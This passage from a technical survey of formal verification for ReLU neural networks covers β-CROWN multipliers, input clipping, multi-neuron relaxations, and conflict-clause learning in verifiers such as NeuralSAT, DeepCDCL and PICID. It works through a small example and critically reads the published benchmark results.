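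In the worked example, the subproblem with r inactive and p active shows the differences. Its constraints are x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0, only q's phase is still unknown, and the true maximum of y is 2.0. The first three rows of the table use the neuron bounds from the root. A limit of exactly 2.5 still leaves the subproblem open.

| Method | Bounds on q's input | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
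| Interval propagation | [−2, 2] | 4.0 | open |
| Linear bound propagation without the split constraints | [−2, 2] | 3.0 | open |
| Linear programming or β-CROWN | [−2, 2] | 2.5 | open |
| Linear bound propagation after shrinking the input box | [0, 2] | 2.0 | refuted |

### From intervals to linear programs

Interval propagation keeps only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Here p and q can each be at most 2 and r is zero, so it bounds y by 4. But p reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and q only when x2 = −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the looseness of interval arithmetic to its failure to track dependencies among hidden neurons.

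Linear bound propagation keeps an expression in the inputs for each neuron. With p = x1 + x2 and q ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, the limit is

y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.

The two x2 terms partly cancel, and the largest value over the square is 3.0. The cancellation becomes less reliable in later layers, where each expression already contains the relaxation errors of earlier layers. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz reduce this problem in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) by introducing new variables for selected neurons, so that later expressions can refer to those neurons instead of their relaxations. They report verifying the ACAS Xu networks faster than the other tools of the time.

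The limit of 3.0 has a second defect, which is that it comes from the point (1, 1), outside the subproblem's constraint x2 ≤ 0. A linear program includes the split constraints, so its optimum moves to (1, 0) and the limit drops to 2.5. No method can get a tighter limit from the same linear constraints, but the verifier has to run a solver on every subproblem, and such solvers are hard to parallelise on a GPU.

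### Split constraints as multipliers

β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, can reach the same limit without a linear-programming solver. Suppose a·x + c is an upper limit on y and the verifier has split a neuron with input z. In the active half z ≥ 0, so adding βz for any β ≥ 0 adds something non-negative and keeps the limit valid. In the inactive half, −βz does the same:

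y ≤ a·x + c + βz (active half)
y ≤ a·x + c − βz (inactive half)

The added term raises the limit at points inside the subproblem but lowers it at points outside, where z has the wrong sign. This helps when the maximum over the box lies outside the subproblem. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, like the weights MN-BaB assigns to its joint constraints.

For the split on r, z is x2 and the limit becomes

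y ≤ 1.5·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2 + 1.

Its largest value over the square is 2.5 + |0.5 − β|. At β = 0 this is the old limit of 3.0, at β = 0.5 it is 2.5, and at β = 1 it is 3.0 again. The constraint from p would get a multiplier of zero, since it already holds at the optimum.

In a deeper network, the verifier adds β or −β to the coefficient of z when the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, then continues substituting, so the pass takes about as much computation as before. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together in a few gradient steps. It can stop at any point because every non-negative β gives a valid limit. Wang and colleagues proved that with optimal multipliers and slopes, this limit equals the linear program's if both methods use the same bounds on hidden neurons.

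The verifier can also use multipliers to detect contradictory phases. Suppose two splits require x2 ≥ 0.1 and x2 ≤ 0. Adding β(x2 − 0.1) for the first and −βx2 for the second lowers the limit by 0.1β everywhere. As β grows, the limit eventually falls below the threshold, and the verifier discards the subproblem. Plain CROWN can't detect such contradictions without an additional linear-programming check.

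The 2021 experiments ran 100 queries per network, with a one-hour limit on each. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, β-CROWN with the BaBSR score averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6% of queries. The *Fast and Complete* verifier, which propagates bounds without split constraints, averaged 695 seconds and timed out on 17%. On the Deep network, β-CROWN reduced the average number of branches from 2,455 to 205 and the average time from 106 to 6 seconds. But on the Base network it averaged about four times as many branches as the older tool, partly because a faster verifier gets through more subproblems before a timeout. Wang and colleagues took the older tool's figures from its own paper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multipliers.

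β-CROWN can even beat the linear program if it also uses multipliers to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. But each hidden neuron then needs multipliers and slopes of its own. With L layers of d neurons, that takes on the order of L²d² variables, or L²d if the neurons in a layer share them. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations therefore compute the hidden bounds once, at the root, and optimise only the output limit during the search. Better hidden bounds can still be worth a lot of time. For some small digit networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on tightening hidden bounds by integer programming before the search began, and found that this helped.

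### Implied phases

The limit of 2.5 in the worked example is too high only because q still has its bounds from the root. The constraints x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ −x2 together give x1 ≥ 0, so the input box shrinks to x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 0]. On this box, even plain intervals show that x1 − x2 is at least 0. The active phase of q is therefore an implied phase, and

y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

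The verifier refutes the subproblem without splitting q.

A phase is implied when the opposite phase would contradict the constraints. If q were inactive here, the only input left would be (0, 0), where y is 0. A verifier can look for implied phases by assuming a phase and checking whether any input still satisfies the constraints. A trial split can yield a lemma in the same way.

Such implications depend on the subproblem. At the root, no single phase in the example determines another. Once r is fixed as inactive, p being active implies that q is active. Once r is fixed as active, q being active implies that p is active. Dependency analysis searches for pairs of neurons linked in this way, and Botoeva and colleagues built the verifier Venus around it in 2020. Venus encodes the verification problem as an integer program with a variable δ for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron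 is active and 0 otherwise. If neuron i being active implies that neuron j is active, the constraint δᵢ ≤ δⱼ rules out the combination of i active and j inactive. The number of pairs grows quickly, and a layer with 1,300 unstable neurons has 844,350.

NeuralSAT's stabilisation step, which Duong and colleagues developed, uses a solver to tighten the bounds of selected unstable neurons one at a time under the current constraints. A neuron with bounds [−0.1, 3] is a better candidate than one with [−2, 3], because raising its lower bound by 0.1 would prove it active. Each success removes a possible split from the whole subtree, but failed attempts also take solver time.

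### Relaxed clipping

Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues' extension of α,β-CROWN, tightens hidden bounds without a solver. Its cheaper version, relaxed clipping, automates the box-shrinking step above. Take a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c ≤ 0. If aᵢ is positive, then

xᵢ ≤ −(c + Σ min(aⱼxⱼ))/aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other inputs and each minimum is over the current box. If aᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower bound on xᵢ. For a single constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains all remaining inputs.

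With several constraints, the result depends on whether the verifier applies them in parallel or in sequence. The parallel version evaluates each one on the old box. In the example, it finds x2 ≤ 0 but not x1 ≥ 0, because x2 could still be 1 when it evaluates p's constraint. The bound on x2 is enough to refute the subproblem, with a limit of 2.33, but not to prove that q is active. The sequential version finds both bounds if it applies r's constraint first. Zhou and colleagues prefer the parallel version because it suits a GPU.

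The constraint for a split in a later layer comes from the neuron's linear bounds. If a·x + c is an upper bound on z, then z ≥ 0 is possible only where a·x + c ≥ 0. After shrinking the box, the verifier re-evaluates all neurons' stored linear bounds on it. In one example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds.

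When the verifier splits inputs, the constraint comes from the output condition. In the example, the root limit is y ≤ x1 + 0.05·x2 + 2.05, and a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5, so x1 must be at least 0.4. If the verifier halves the range of x1, the left half is empty and the right half shrinks to [0.4, 1]. The limit on y there is 2.56, and the new linear bound excludes x1 values below 0.96. After another split, only [0.96, 1] remains, and its limit is 2.14, below the required 2.5. The verifier has bounded three boxes, compared with seven when halving without clipping.

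This example clips after splitting, so that both halves can use the parent's linear bound. Zhou and colleagues call this reordering, and it usually removes more than clipping the parent before splitting.

### Complete clipping

A box can be a poor description of what remains. The constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts the square in half along a diagonal, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square. Complete clipping applies the constraint to each neuron's bounds directly. Suppose the example had another neuron with input x1 + 0.5·x2. Its lower bound over the square is −1.5. With a multiplier β for the constraint, the lower bound becomes

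−|1 − β| − |0.5 − β|.

This expression changes slope only at β = 0.5 and β = 1, where one of the terms is zero, so its best value, −0.5, is at one of these breakpoints or at β = 0. In general, the verifier sorts the breakpoints, one per input, and picks the best, which gives the exact bound for a single constraint.

For several constraints, the method tunes one multiplier at a time, and this can get stuck. To find a lower bound for q's input under the constraints from both p and r, it has to maximise

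−|1 − βₚ| − |βᵣ − βₚ − 1|.

Starting from zero, it can raise βᵣ to 1 and obtain a bound of −1. Changing either multiplier alone then does not improve the bound further, although setting βₚ = 1 and βᵣ = 2 would raise it to 0 and prove q active. Shrinking the box first avoids the problem here. Once x2 lies in [−1, 0], the constraint from p is enough by itself, and the method is exact.

The loss seems small in practice. Zhou and colleagues compared the method with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on 30 million bound computations from one ACAS Xu query. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round with an average error of 0.00085. Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with an average error of 0.0007. Most of Gurobi's time went into preparing each problem, so stopping it after a single iteration saved little time.

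Complete clipping takes too much computation to apply to every neuron in a large network, so the verifier applies it only to those with the highest BaBSR intercepts. The score used to choose splits is therefore also used to choose neurons that might not need splitting once their bounds are tightened.

### Measured savings from clipping

The first section compared the less and more computationally intensive versions on three benchmarks with input splits. The next table adds results for the search without clipping and uses relaxed clipping with reordering. Times are totals over the verified queries.

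| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping, whereas relaxed clipping reduced both the number of subproblems and the time.

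The time saved on acasxu comes almost entirely from two hard queries. One took 19.2 seconds without clipping, 2.6 with relaxed clipping and 3.6 with complete clipping. The other timed out without clipping but took less than 8 seconds with either version. The 281-second total appears to include the 120-second timeout, although the paper says it covers only verified queries. On the remaining queries, both versions halved the number of subproblems, but the average time stayed at 1.03 seconds with relaxed clipping and rose to 1.10 with complete clipping.

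Complete clipping was most useful on problems that take days. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that neural controllers for a simulated quadrotor were stable, with a limit of three days per problem. On one problem, the search without clipping timed out, relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion. Both kinds of clipping took about the same time per subproblem. On a problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

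Zhou and colleagues added complete clipping to β-CROWN for neuron splits. The table shows the share of queries verified and, for the verified queries, the mean number of subproblems and the mean time.

| Benchmark | Verified, without | Verified, with | Subproblems, without | Subproblems, with | Time, without | Time, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 45.5% | 12,621 | 1,037 | 5.3 s | 1.4 s |
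| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 43.0% | 6,109 | 4,462 | 4.0 s | 4.2 s |
| oval22 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 30,950 | 20,191 | 29.4 s | 28.2 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 63.0% | 1,536 | 153 | 8.2 s | 6.6 s |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 831 | 188 | 8.7 s | 9.5 s |
| Vision transformer | 59.0% | 61.0% | 150 | 85 | 22.0 s | 10.8 s |

The comparison is clearest on CNN-A-Adv, where clipping didn't change the share of queries verified but cut the number of subproblems by 92% and the time by 74%. In the other rows, clipping verified additional queries that were probably harder, which may explain why the mean time on TinyImageNet rose even though the number of subproblems fell by 77%. The vision transformer has activations other than ReLU, so the method isn't limited to networks with two phases per neuron.

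### Constraints on several neurons

Everything so far relaxes each neuron separately, which discards information even when every individual bound is exact. At the root of the example, the two triangles give p + q ≤ x1 + 2. Checking the four phase combinations of p and q gives a tighter bound on p + q − x1:

| Phases | p + q − x1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| both active | x1 | 1 |
| p active, q inactive | x2 | 1 |
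| p inactive, q active | −x2 | 1 |
| both inactive | −x1 | 1 |

So p + q ≤ x1 + 1 on the whole square. With this joint constraint, the limit on y falls from 3.1 to 2.1, and the verifier proves UNSAT without any split. But the number of combinations doubles with each neuron added to the group, and a layer contains many possible groups.

Ferrari and colleagues' MN-BaB uses such constraints throughout the search. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the oval22 benchmark, MN-BaB verified 19 queries in 137 seconds on average, and β-CROWN verified 20 in 29 seconds. However, MN-BaB's figures come from the 2022 competition, and β-CROWN ran on newer hardware.

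In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons with a score adapted from a branching heuristic, since a neuron that is worth splitting probably also has a loose relaxation. The method considers 4 combinations of coefficients for two neurons and 20 for three, and would need 72 for four. For each combination of coefficients, it computes a separate bound in every combination of phases and keeps the weakest, as in the table above. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.

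Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou but used it only before the first split, because repeating it at every node would take too long. They compared it with Marabou's usual single-neuron bounds and with a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all neurons. All the networks classify handwritten digits, and several use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Each query had a time limit of 235 minutes.

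| Network | Queries | Solved, single-neuron | Solved, selected neurons | Solved, nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

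The selective version solved 99 more queries than the single-neuron bounds, but 65 of these came from one network. It was slower on dozens of easy queries, which didn't need the tighter bounds. Generating constraints for nearly all neurons usually used up the time limit, but it solved every query on the network with bilinear and softmax activations, including seven that the selective version did not solve.

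## Learning clauses from refuted subproblems

When the bounding step refutes a subproblem, an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier just discards it. But the refutation may depend on only some of the phases on the path to that subproblem. If two of twenty phases were enough, no counterexample can have both, and the verifier can skip every other subproblem that includes them. A conflict clause is a statement that rules out such a combination. SAT solvers have learned conflict clauses since the 1990s, and several neural network verifiers have adopted the method.

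### Phases as Boolean variables

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. To use such a solver, a verifier gives each unstable neuron a Boolean variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The clauses contain no weights or bounds, so a second component, the theory solver, checks whether the chosen phases are arithmetically possible. The theory solver is the bounding step, a linear-programming solver, or both.

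This design has the name DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying search in the early 1960s, and T for "theory". Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, used it for their verifier NeuralSAT, which repeats four steps:

1. Unit propagation looks for clauses in which every condition but one is already false. The remaining condition must hold, so the solver fixes that phase.
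2. The theory solver bounds the resulting subproblem. It may refute the subproblem or find implied phases, which it passes back to the SAT solver.
3. If there is no contradiction, the solver picks an unstable neuron and tries one of its phases. This choice is a decision, and the solver numbers its decisions in order.
4. If there is a contradiction, the solver learns a conflict clause and undoes decisions until the clause leaves only one phase possible for some neuron.

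The search ends with UNSAT when a contradiction remains and there are no decisions left to undo.

The last step can undo many decisions at once, which is called backjumping. Suppose a learned clause rules out the combination of decisions 3 and 20. Ordinary depth-first search would undo only decision 20 and try the other phase of that neuron. A backjumping solver undoes decisions 4 to 20 and keeps decision 3. Unit propagation then immediately fixes the neuron from decision 20 in its other phase. Decisions 4 to 19 didn't contribute to the contradiction, so the solver can choose different neurons in their place.

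### Why clauses have to be short

The simplest conflict clause negates every decision on the path. It is valid because the verifier has refuted that combination of decisions, but it prunes nothing new in the same tree. Every other branch takes the opposite phase at some decision on the path, so it already satisfies the clause. The clause becomes useful only if the verifier drops decisions that the refutation didn't depend on.

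The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the verifier always splits r first, then p, then q. Without learning, it examines nine nodes:

| Node | Phases fixed so far | Upper limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.1 | split on r |
| 2 | r inactive | 2.67 | split on p |
| 3 | r inactive, p inactive | 2.0 | refuted |
| 4 | r inactive, p active | 2.0 | refuted |
| 5 | r active | 2.77 | split on p |
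| 6 | r active, p inactive | 0.1 | refuted |
| 7 | r active, p active | 2.77 | split on q |
| 8 | r active, p active, q inactive | 2.1 | refuted |
| 9 | r active, p active, q active | 2.1 | refuted |

Negating both decisions at node 3 gives the clause "r is active or p is active". Nodes 4 to 9 all satisfy it, so the verifier still has to examine them all. But the refutation doesn't depend on r's phase. If p is inactive, y is at most q + 0.1r, which cannot exceed 2.1 in either case. The verifier can therefore learn the shorter clause "p is active", which also applies in the other half of the tree. When the search reaches node 5, unit propagation fixes p as active before the bounding step. Node 5 is then the same subproblem as node 7, node 6 is no longer needed, and the tree has seven nodes.

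The verifier finishes even sooner if it examines the active half of r first. Node 6 again gives "p is active", and node 8 gives "q is active", because y is at most 2 + 0.1 when q is zero. At node 9, y equals 2·x1 + 0.1r, which is at most 2.1, so p and q cannot both be active. These three clauses cannot all hold, and none of them involves r, so the SAT solver reports UNSAT after six nodes, without examining the half where r is inactive.

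These counts assume that the verifier keeps its place in the tree. A backjumping solver that learns "p is active" at node 3 returns to the root and bounds it again with p active. It needs eight bounding steps in total if it then has to split r again, but only six if it can split q instead. Backjumping therefore helps when the next decisions are better than the ones it undid.

Long clauses can still help in a different tree, for example after a restart with another splitting order. A verifier can also turn clauses into linear constraints or keep them for later queries, as the next section describes.

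### NeuralSAT's implication graph

NeuralSAT shortens clauses by tracing implied phases back to the decisions that caused them. It stores the reasons in an implication graph, which has a node for each fixed phase and arrows from the phases that implied it. Suppose the solver has clauses equivalent to these statements:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
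- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

The third decision made neuron 5 inactive, and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. Unit propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which violates the last statement. Conflict analysis starts from this clause and replaces each implied phase with its reasons. Logicians call each replacement a resolution step. Neuron 3 was active because neuron 1 was active and neuron 5 was inactive, neuron 4 because neuron 2 was active, and neuron 2 because neuron 1 was active. This leaves the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". The solver returns to the third decision and makes neuron 1 inactive.

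This method removes implied phases, but it does not identify which decisions the arithmetic depends on. At node 3 of the worked example, both phases are decisions and neither implies the other. The graph does not record that r has only a small effect on y, so if the analysis starts from both phases, the clause remains "r is active or p is active".

NeuralSAT restarts its search after 300 nodes or 50 seconds, discarding its decisions but keeping its learned clauses, and then splits neurons in a different order. In 2023, Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 difficult UNSAT queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes per query and at most three restarts. NeuralSAT solved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without. The median number of decisions fell by 9%.

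Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the value of restarts. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would help little without clauses, because they would only shuffle the search order. But the order alone can make a large difference, as the choice of first split does in the worked example. Testing a version that restarted and deleted its clauses would have shown how much of the gain came from learning. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 queries without learning clauses in this experiment.

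### Pruned assignments and pruned nodes

Duong and colleagues also estimate the effect of clause learning. Their largest network has 62,464 neurons, and its learned clauses contain 16 phases on average. A clause of that length leaves the other 62,448 neurons free, so it rules out 2^62448 combinations of phases. They use this number to help explain why NeuralSAT handles large networks.

The number correctly counts assignments, but a verifier never examines assignments one by one. A verifier that learns no clauses also rules out 2^62448 assignments when it refutes a single subproblem at depth 16, and this is only one in 65,536 of all assignments. The count also depends on neurons that don't affect the search. Adding a thousand neurons that are always active would multiply the number of assignments each clause rules out by 2^1000, while the search tree could stay the same.

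The worked example has eight assignments. The clause "r is active or p is active" rules out two of them and saves no nodes. The clause "p is active" rules out four and saves two nodes in the first search order above. The useful measure is how many nodes the verifier would have visited without the clause, and finding it requires running the search with and without the clause.

An average length of 16 does not show that the clauses are short compared with the paths they came from, because negating whole paths would also give clauses of this length if the verifier refutes most subproblems after about 16 splits. A clause of 16 neurons forces the phase of one only after the search has fixed the other 15 in the same phases as in the refuted subproblem.

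Duong and colleagues support their explanation by comparing NeuralSAT with Marabou, which could not run on the larger networks. The comparison is weak evidence about clause learning, because the two tools also differ in their bounding methods and GPU use. On the two benchmarks that both tools could run, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 173 queries UNSAT and NeuralSAT proved 171.

### Shortening clauses with linear programs

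Planet was the first verifier to combine a SAT solver with a relaxation of the network. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) modified the search procedure of the SAT solver MiniSat and used a separate library to solve the linear programs. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), both Planet and Reluplex analysed conflicts to find combinations of splits that could not lead to a counterexample. Duong and colleagues argue that both tools still lost much of the benefit because they handled the ReLU phases mostly inside the theory solver.

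Planet found its clauses by solving further linear programs after a refutation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, adopted a technique of this kind, called elastic filtering. It starts from the decisions on a refuted path and looks for a smaller set that is still contradictory:

1. Give the constraints of each decision a slack variable, which measures how far a solution may violate them.
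2. Minimise the sum of the slacks.
3. Take the decision with the largest slack and set its slack to zero, so that the solution must now respect it.
4. Repeat until the linear program has no solution. The decisions with zero slack form the conflict.

At node 3 of the worked example, the decisions require p = 0 and r = 0, while the query requires y ≥ 2.5. Since q is at most 2, the way to reach 2.5 with the least slack is to set p to 0.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, which needs a slack of 0.5 for p and none for r. The method then enforces p = 0. The second linear program has no solution because q + 0.1r is at most 2.1, so the method learns "p is active".

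Analyzing each refutation can require solving several linear programs, which Liu and colleagues found often took a long time. Their verifier, DeepCDCL, therefore runs the analysis in separate threads. Solver threads put refuted paths into one pool, and analysis threads turn them into clauses in a second pool that all solvers can read. The analysis threads process only the most recent path, so they don't spend time on parts of the tree that the search left long ago.

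Elastic filtering can also fail if the linear program is weaker than the bounding step that refuted the path, because the program may still have a solution with every decision enforced. DeepCDCL first checks all the decisions together and stops if they don't produce a contradiction. Otherwise it uses binary search to find a smaller set.

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou in 2024, using 20 threads for each. DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou, apparently on the ACAS Xu networks, where each tool had half an hour per query. On digit classifiers, with an hour per query, DeepCDCL solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. Marabou took 1,478 times as long as DeepCDCL on one UNSAT query.

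A case study shows how short clauses can produce such differences. On one query about a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou explored 179 nodes and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL first found that one neuron, a, could not be active. It then found that a second neuron, b, could not be active while a was inactive, so b had to be inactive too. With b fixed, further deduction ruled out the active phase of a third neuron, c. Another clause ruled out c's inactive phase, which completed the proof.

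The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of such clauses, because DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times and uses simpler data structures than Marabou for backtracking. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepCDCL lost SAT queries because, like any depth-first search, it can get stuck in a subtree that contains no counterexample, while Marabou's threads search more widely.

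### Farkas proofs

A verifier can avoid the extra linear programs by recording why each refutation is correct. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations obviously contradicts the bounds. The verifier can store these weights as a short proof, which takes a few multiplications and additions to check.

At node 8 of the worked example, r and p are active and q is inactive. One equation is enough for the proof:

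p + q + 0.1r − y = 0

The known bounds are p ≤ 2, q ≤ 0, r ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5, so the left side is at most 2 + 0 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −0.4 and cannot be zero. Only q ≤ 0 comes from a decision. The other bounds hold at the root or belong to the query. The proof doesn't use the decisions on p and r, so it directly gives the clause "q is active".

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such proofs to Marabou and suggested using them to learn conflict clauses. A run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, so saving a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Instead, Marabou stores one list of weights for each current bound and updates it whenever the bound changes. Producing proofs this way increased the running time on the ACAS Xu networks by 5.7% on average.

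Some deductions use the ReLU itself and don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou saves these deductions as lemmas, each with its own proof. A refutation may depend on a lemma, which may depend on earlier lemmas and on decisions.

### Removing unnecessary lemmas

A verifier derives many lemmas that it never needs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to remove them. One is dependency analysis, which traces back from each refutation to find the lemmas it used, directly or through other lemmas, and removes the rest.

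The second method also removes lemmas that a proof used but could do without. Suppose the left side of the final equation is at most −2, and one lemma lowered it from −1 to −2. Without the lemma, the sum is still negative, so the proof remains valid. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by their contribution and removes the smallest ones first, as long as the sum stays below zero. (As printed, the test also allows a sum of exactly zero, which would not be a contradiction.)

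On the ACAS Xu networks, dependency analysis alone shrank the average proof from about 302,000 entries to 59,000 by removing entries that no refutation depended on. Using both methods shrank it to 53,000. Across six benchmarks, the two methods together reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%. They increased verification time by up to 24%, although it fell slightly on one benchmark.

Smaller proofs also need less memory. With a 16-gigabyte limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT. The version with both methods ran out of memory on 11 and proved 104 UNSAT. It learned no clauses, so the improvement came entirely from better use of memory.

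### PICID's clauses

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, combine these proofs with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL manages the decisions, the clauses and backjumping, and Marabou checks the arithmetic. Whenever Marabou refutes a subproblem, PICID constructs a clause from the proof:

1. Compute the weighted sum of equations and note which bounds it uses. A variable with a positive coefficient needs its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient needs its lower bound.
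2. If a decision produced the bound, add the opposite phase to the clause. If a lemma produced it, add the lemma to a list. Bounds from the original query require nothing.
3. Remove from the list any lemmas that the proof can do without, using the minimisation method above.
4. Repeat the procedure for the proof of each remaining lemma, considering only lemmas that Marabou learned earlier, and add the resulting phases to the clause.

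The last restriction prevents circular reasoning. PICID also stores the result for each lemma, so it never analyses the same lemma twice. When Marabou finds an implied phase, the same procedure can produce a clause that explains it, which CaDiCaL needs for its conflict analysis.

Step 3 makes clauses shorter because an unnecessary lemma may depend on decisions that nothing else in the proof needs. But the algorithm never tries to remove a decision that appears directly in the sum. At node 3 of the worked example, the bounds are p ≤ 0, q ≤ 2 and r ≤ 0, so the sum is at most −0.5. Replacing r ≤ 0 with the original bound r ≤ 1 would raise this maximum to −0.4, which is still a contradiction. PICID keeps r because the bound used in the proof came from a decision. Applying the minimisation test to decisions as well would remove r and shorten the clause.

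The table compares the methods on two refuted nodes. It uses the most direct proof for PICID and starts the implication graph from every phase on the path.

| Method | Clause from node 3 | Clause from node 8 | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negating all decisions | r active or p active | r inactive, p inactive or q active | none |
| Implication graph | r active or p active | r inactive, p inactive or q active | tracing implied phases |
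| Elastic filtering | p active | q active | two linear programs per node |
| PICID | r active or p active | q active | analysing the existing proof |

Elastic filtering finds the shortest clause in both cases but has to solve new problems. PICID finds it in only one case but reuses work that a proof-producing verifier already does. The length of PICID's clauses also depends on which proof Marabou finds, since a different proof of the same refutation might avoid r at node 3.

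### PICID's results

The 2026 version of the PICID paper compares the tool with proof-producing Marabou. Both tools produced proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent program can check. The CERSYVE networks come from control systems, and the SafeNLP networks process language. The speedups are ratios of average times on queries that all the tested methods solved, and a value below 1 means PICID was slower.

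| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT, Marabou | UNSAT, PICID | Speedup, UNSAT | SAT, Marabou | SAT, PICID | Speedup, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 2.3 | 40 | 42 | 1.9 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 | 8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 5.0 | 578 | 620 | 2.2 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 165 | 209 | 4.6 | 36 | 25 | 0.66 |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs on UNSAT queries, and 0.66 to 2.9 times as fast on SAT queries. Part of the advantage arises because writing Alethe proofs slows Marabou down. When Marabou used its native proof format instead, PICID was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast on the same UNSAT queries, even though it still wrote the more detailed Alethe proofs.

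In the original MNIST_FC benchmark, a property is violated if any of the nine other digits can score higher than the correct one. PICID cannot yet handle such an "or" in a single query, so Isac and colleagues divided each property into nine queries. A property is safe only if all nine are UNSAT, so the 44 additional UNSAT answers don't mean that PICID proved 44 more properties.

On the same benchmark, the number of counterexamples found fell from 36 to 25. DeepCDCL also solved fewer SAT queries on digit classifiers. Its developers' explanation is that a clause removes regions that contain no counterexample but doesn't necessarily guide the search towards one that does, and this may apply here too. When PICID divided each query among 16 processor cores, it found 54 counterexamples.

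These experiments don't isolate the effect of the clauses either. PICID chooses its splits by combining Marabou's usual heuristic with VSIDS, a rule from SAT solving that favours variables in recently learned clauses. Splitting on different neurons can change the size of the tree even if no clause prunes a node. PICID also discards unnecessary lemmas, which by itself allowed Marabou to solve more ACAS Xu queries in the earlier experiment. That cannot easily explain the speedups on queries that both tools solved, since discarding lemmas made Marabou about 11% slower on ACAS Xu. Separating the effect of the clauses from that of the decision rule would require running PICID with the same rule but without learned clauses and comparing the number of nodes. The paper reports times and solved queries but no tree sizes.

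Parallel solving sped up PICID far less than in proportion to the number of cores. On the ACAS Xu UNSAT queries that all methods solved, using 16 cores reduced its average time from 226 to 128 seconds. The parallel workers don't share clauses, so several may learn the same one. Isac and colleagues suspect that this repeated work also explains why proofs from parallel runs take longer to check.

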